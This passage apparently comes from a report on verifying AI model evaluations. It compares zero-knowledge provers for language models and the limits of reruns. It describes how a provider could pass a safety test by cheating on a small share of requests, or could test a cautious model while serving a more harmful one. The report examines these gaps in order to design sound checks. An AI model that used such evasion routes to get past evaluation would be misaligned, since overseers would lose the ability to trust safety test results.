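Proving takes a lot of computation because the proof has to account for every intermediate number, using exact arithmetic that AI chips handle poorly. South and colleagues demonstrated their method on small models and needed a separate proof for every token. The computation required has since fallen a lot. The figures in the table come from the systems' developers and are not directly comparable. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports the figure for zkLLM, an early prover for language models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes Solberg's own system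 and Anthropic's FlashProve.

| System | What it proved | Reported speed | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13-billion-parameter model, one pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds, one GPU | Slow |
| Sable | 32-billion-parameter model, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds, one GPU | Not zero-knowledge |
| FlashProve | 401-billion-parameter model that uses 16 billion per token | About 111 tokens a second, one GPU | By default, each proof checks only one output token |
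| Lim and Yong | 70-billion-parameter model, 5 of 163 parts | 1,259 seconds, no GPU | Would miss a single false part about 98% of the time |

Proving all 500 answers with Sable would take at most about 13 hours on one GPU and cost about $32, if each question and answer fit in 4,096 tokens. That is affordable for a single test, but a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, which is a heavy burden for a permanent service. Solberg also warns that proofs of this kind would leak secret weights after about 20,000 uses, so Sable currently suits open models.

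Sable's proofs apply to a modified model that uses exact integers instead of the usual rounded arithmetic. This model picks the same next token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions. The integer versions of two other models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard benchmarks, so the effect on a total score may be small. Even so, the proof covers the model the public uses only if the developer serves the integer version.

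Guo and colleagues avoid this by letting the provider run its normal software and prove, for a random sample of requests, how far its outputs are from those of an ideal version of the model. They report about 1 percent overhead. But they assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10 percent of requests, because it wants to save money. A host that wants to pass a safety test can do so by cheating on only 3 or 4 percent.

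### When both machines run the wrong model

A rerun compares two results, so it can't detect an error that both share. Suppose the developer submits a cautious model for testing and gives the second machine the same weights. Both runs produce 20 harmful answers, and a zero-knowledge proof would also confirm that count. If the public gets a different model that would have given 40, nothing in the test would show it.

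The evaluator has to look for the substitution in the public service. South and colleagues suggest letting users challenge the developer to prove that an answer came from weights whose hash matches the tested model's. Without the developer's help, an evaluator can only compare the public model's behaviour with the tested model's. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) finds significant problems with checks based on text alone. Checks that use token probabilities work better but are still not accurate enough, and they need an API that reveals those probabilities.

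Reruns also can't reveal a run the host never declared, such as an earlier attempt with a worse score. Network taps could record it, but only if it happened in the monitored data centre.
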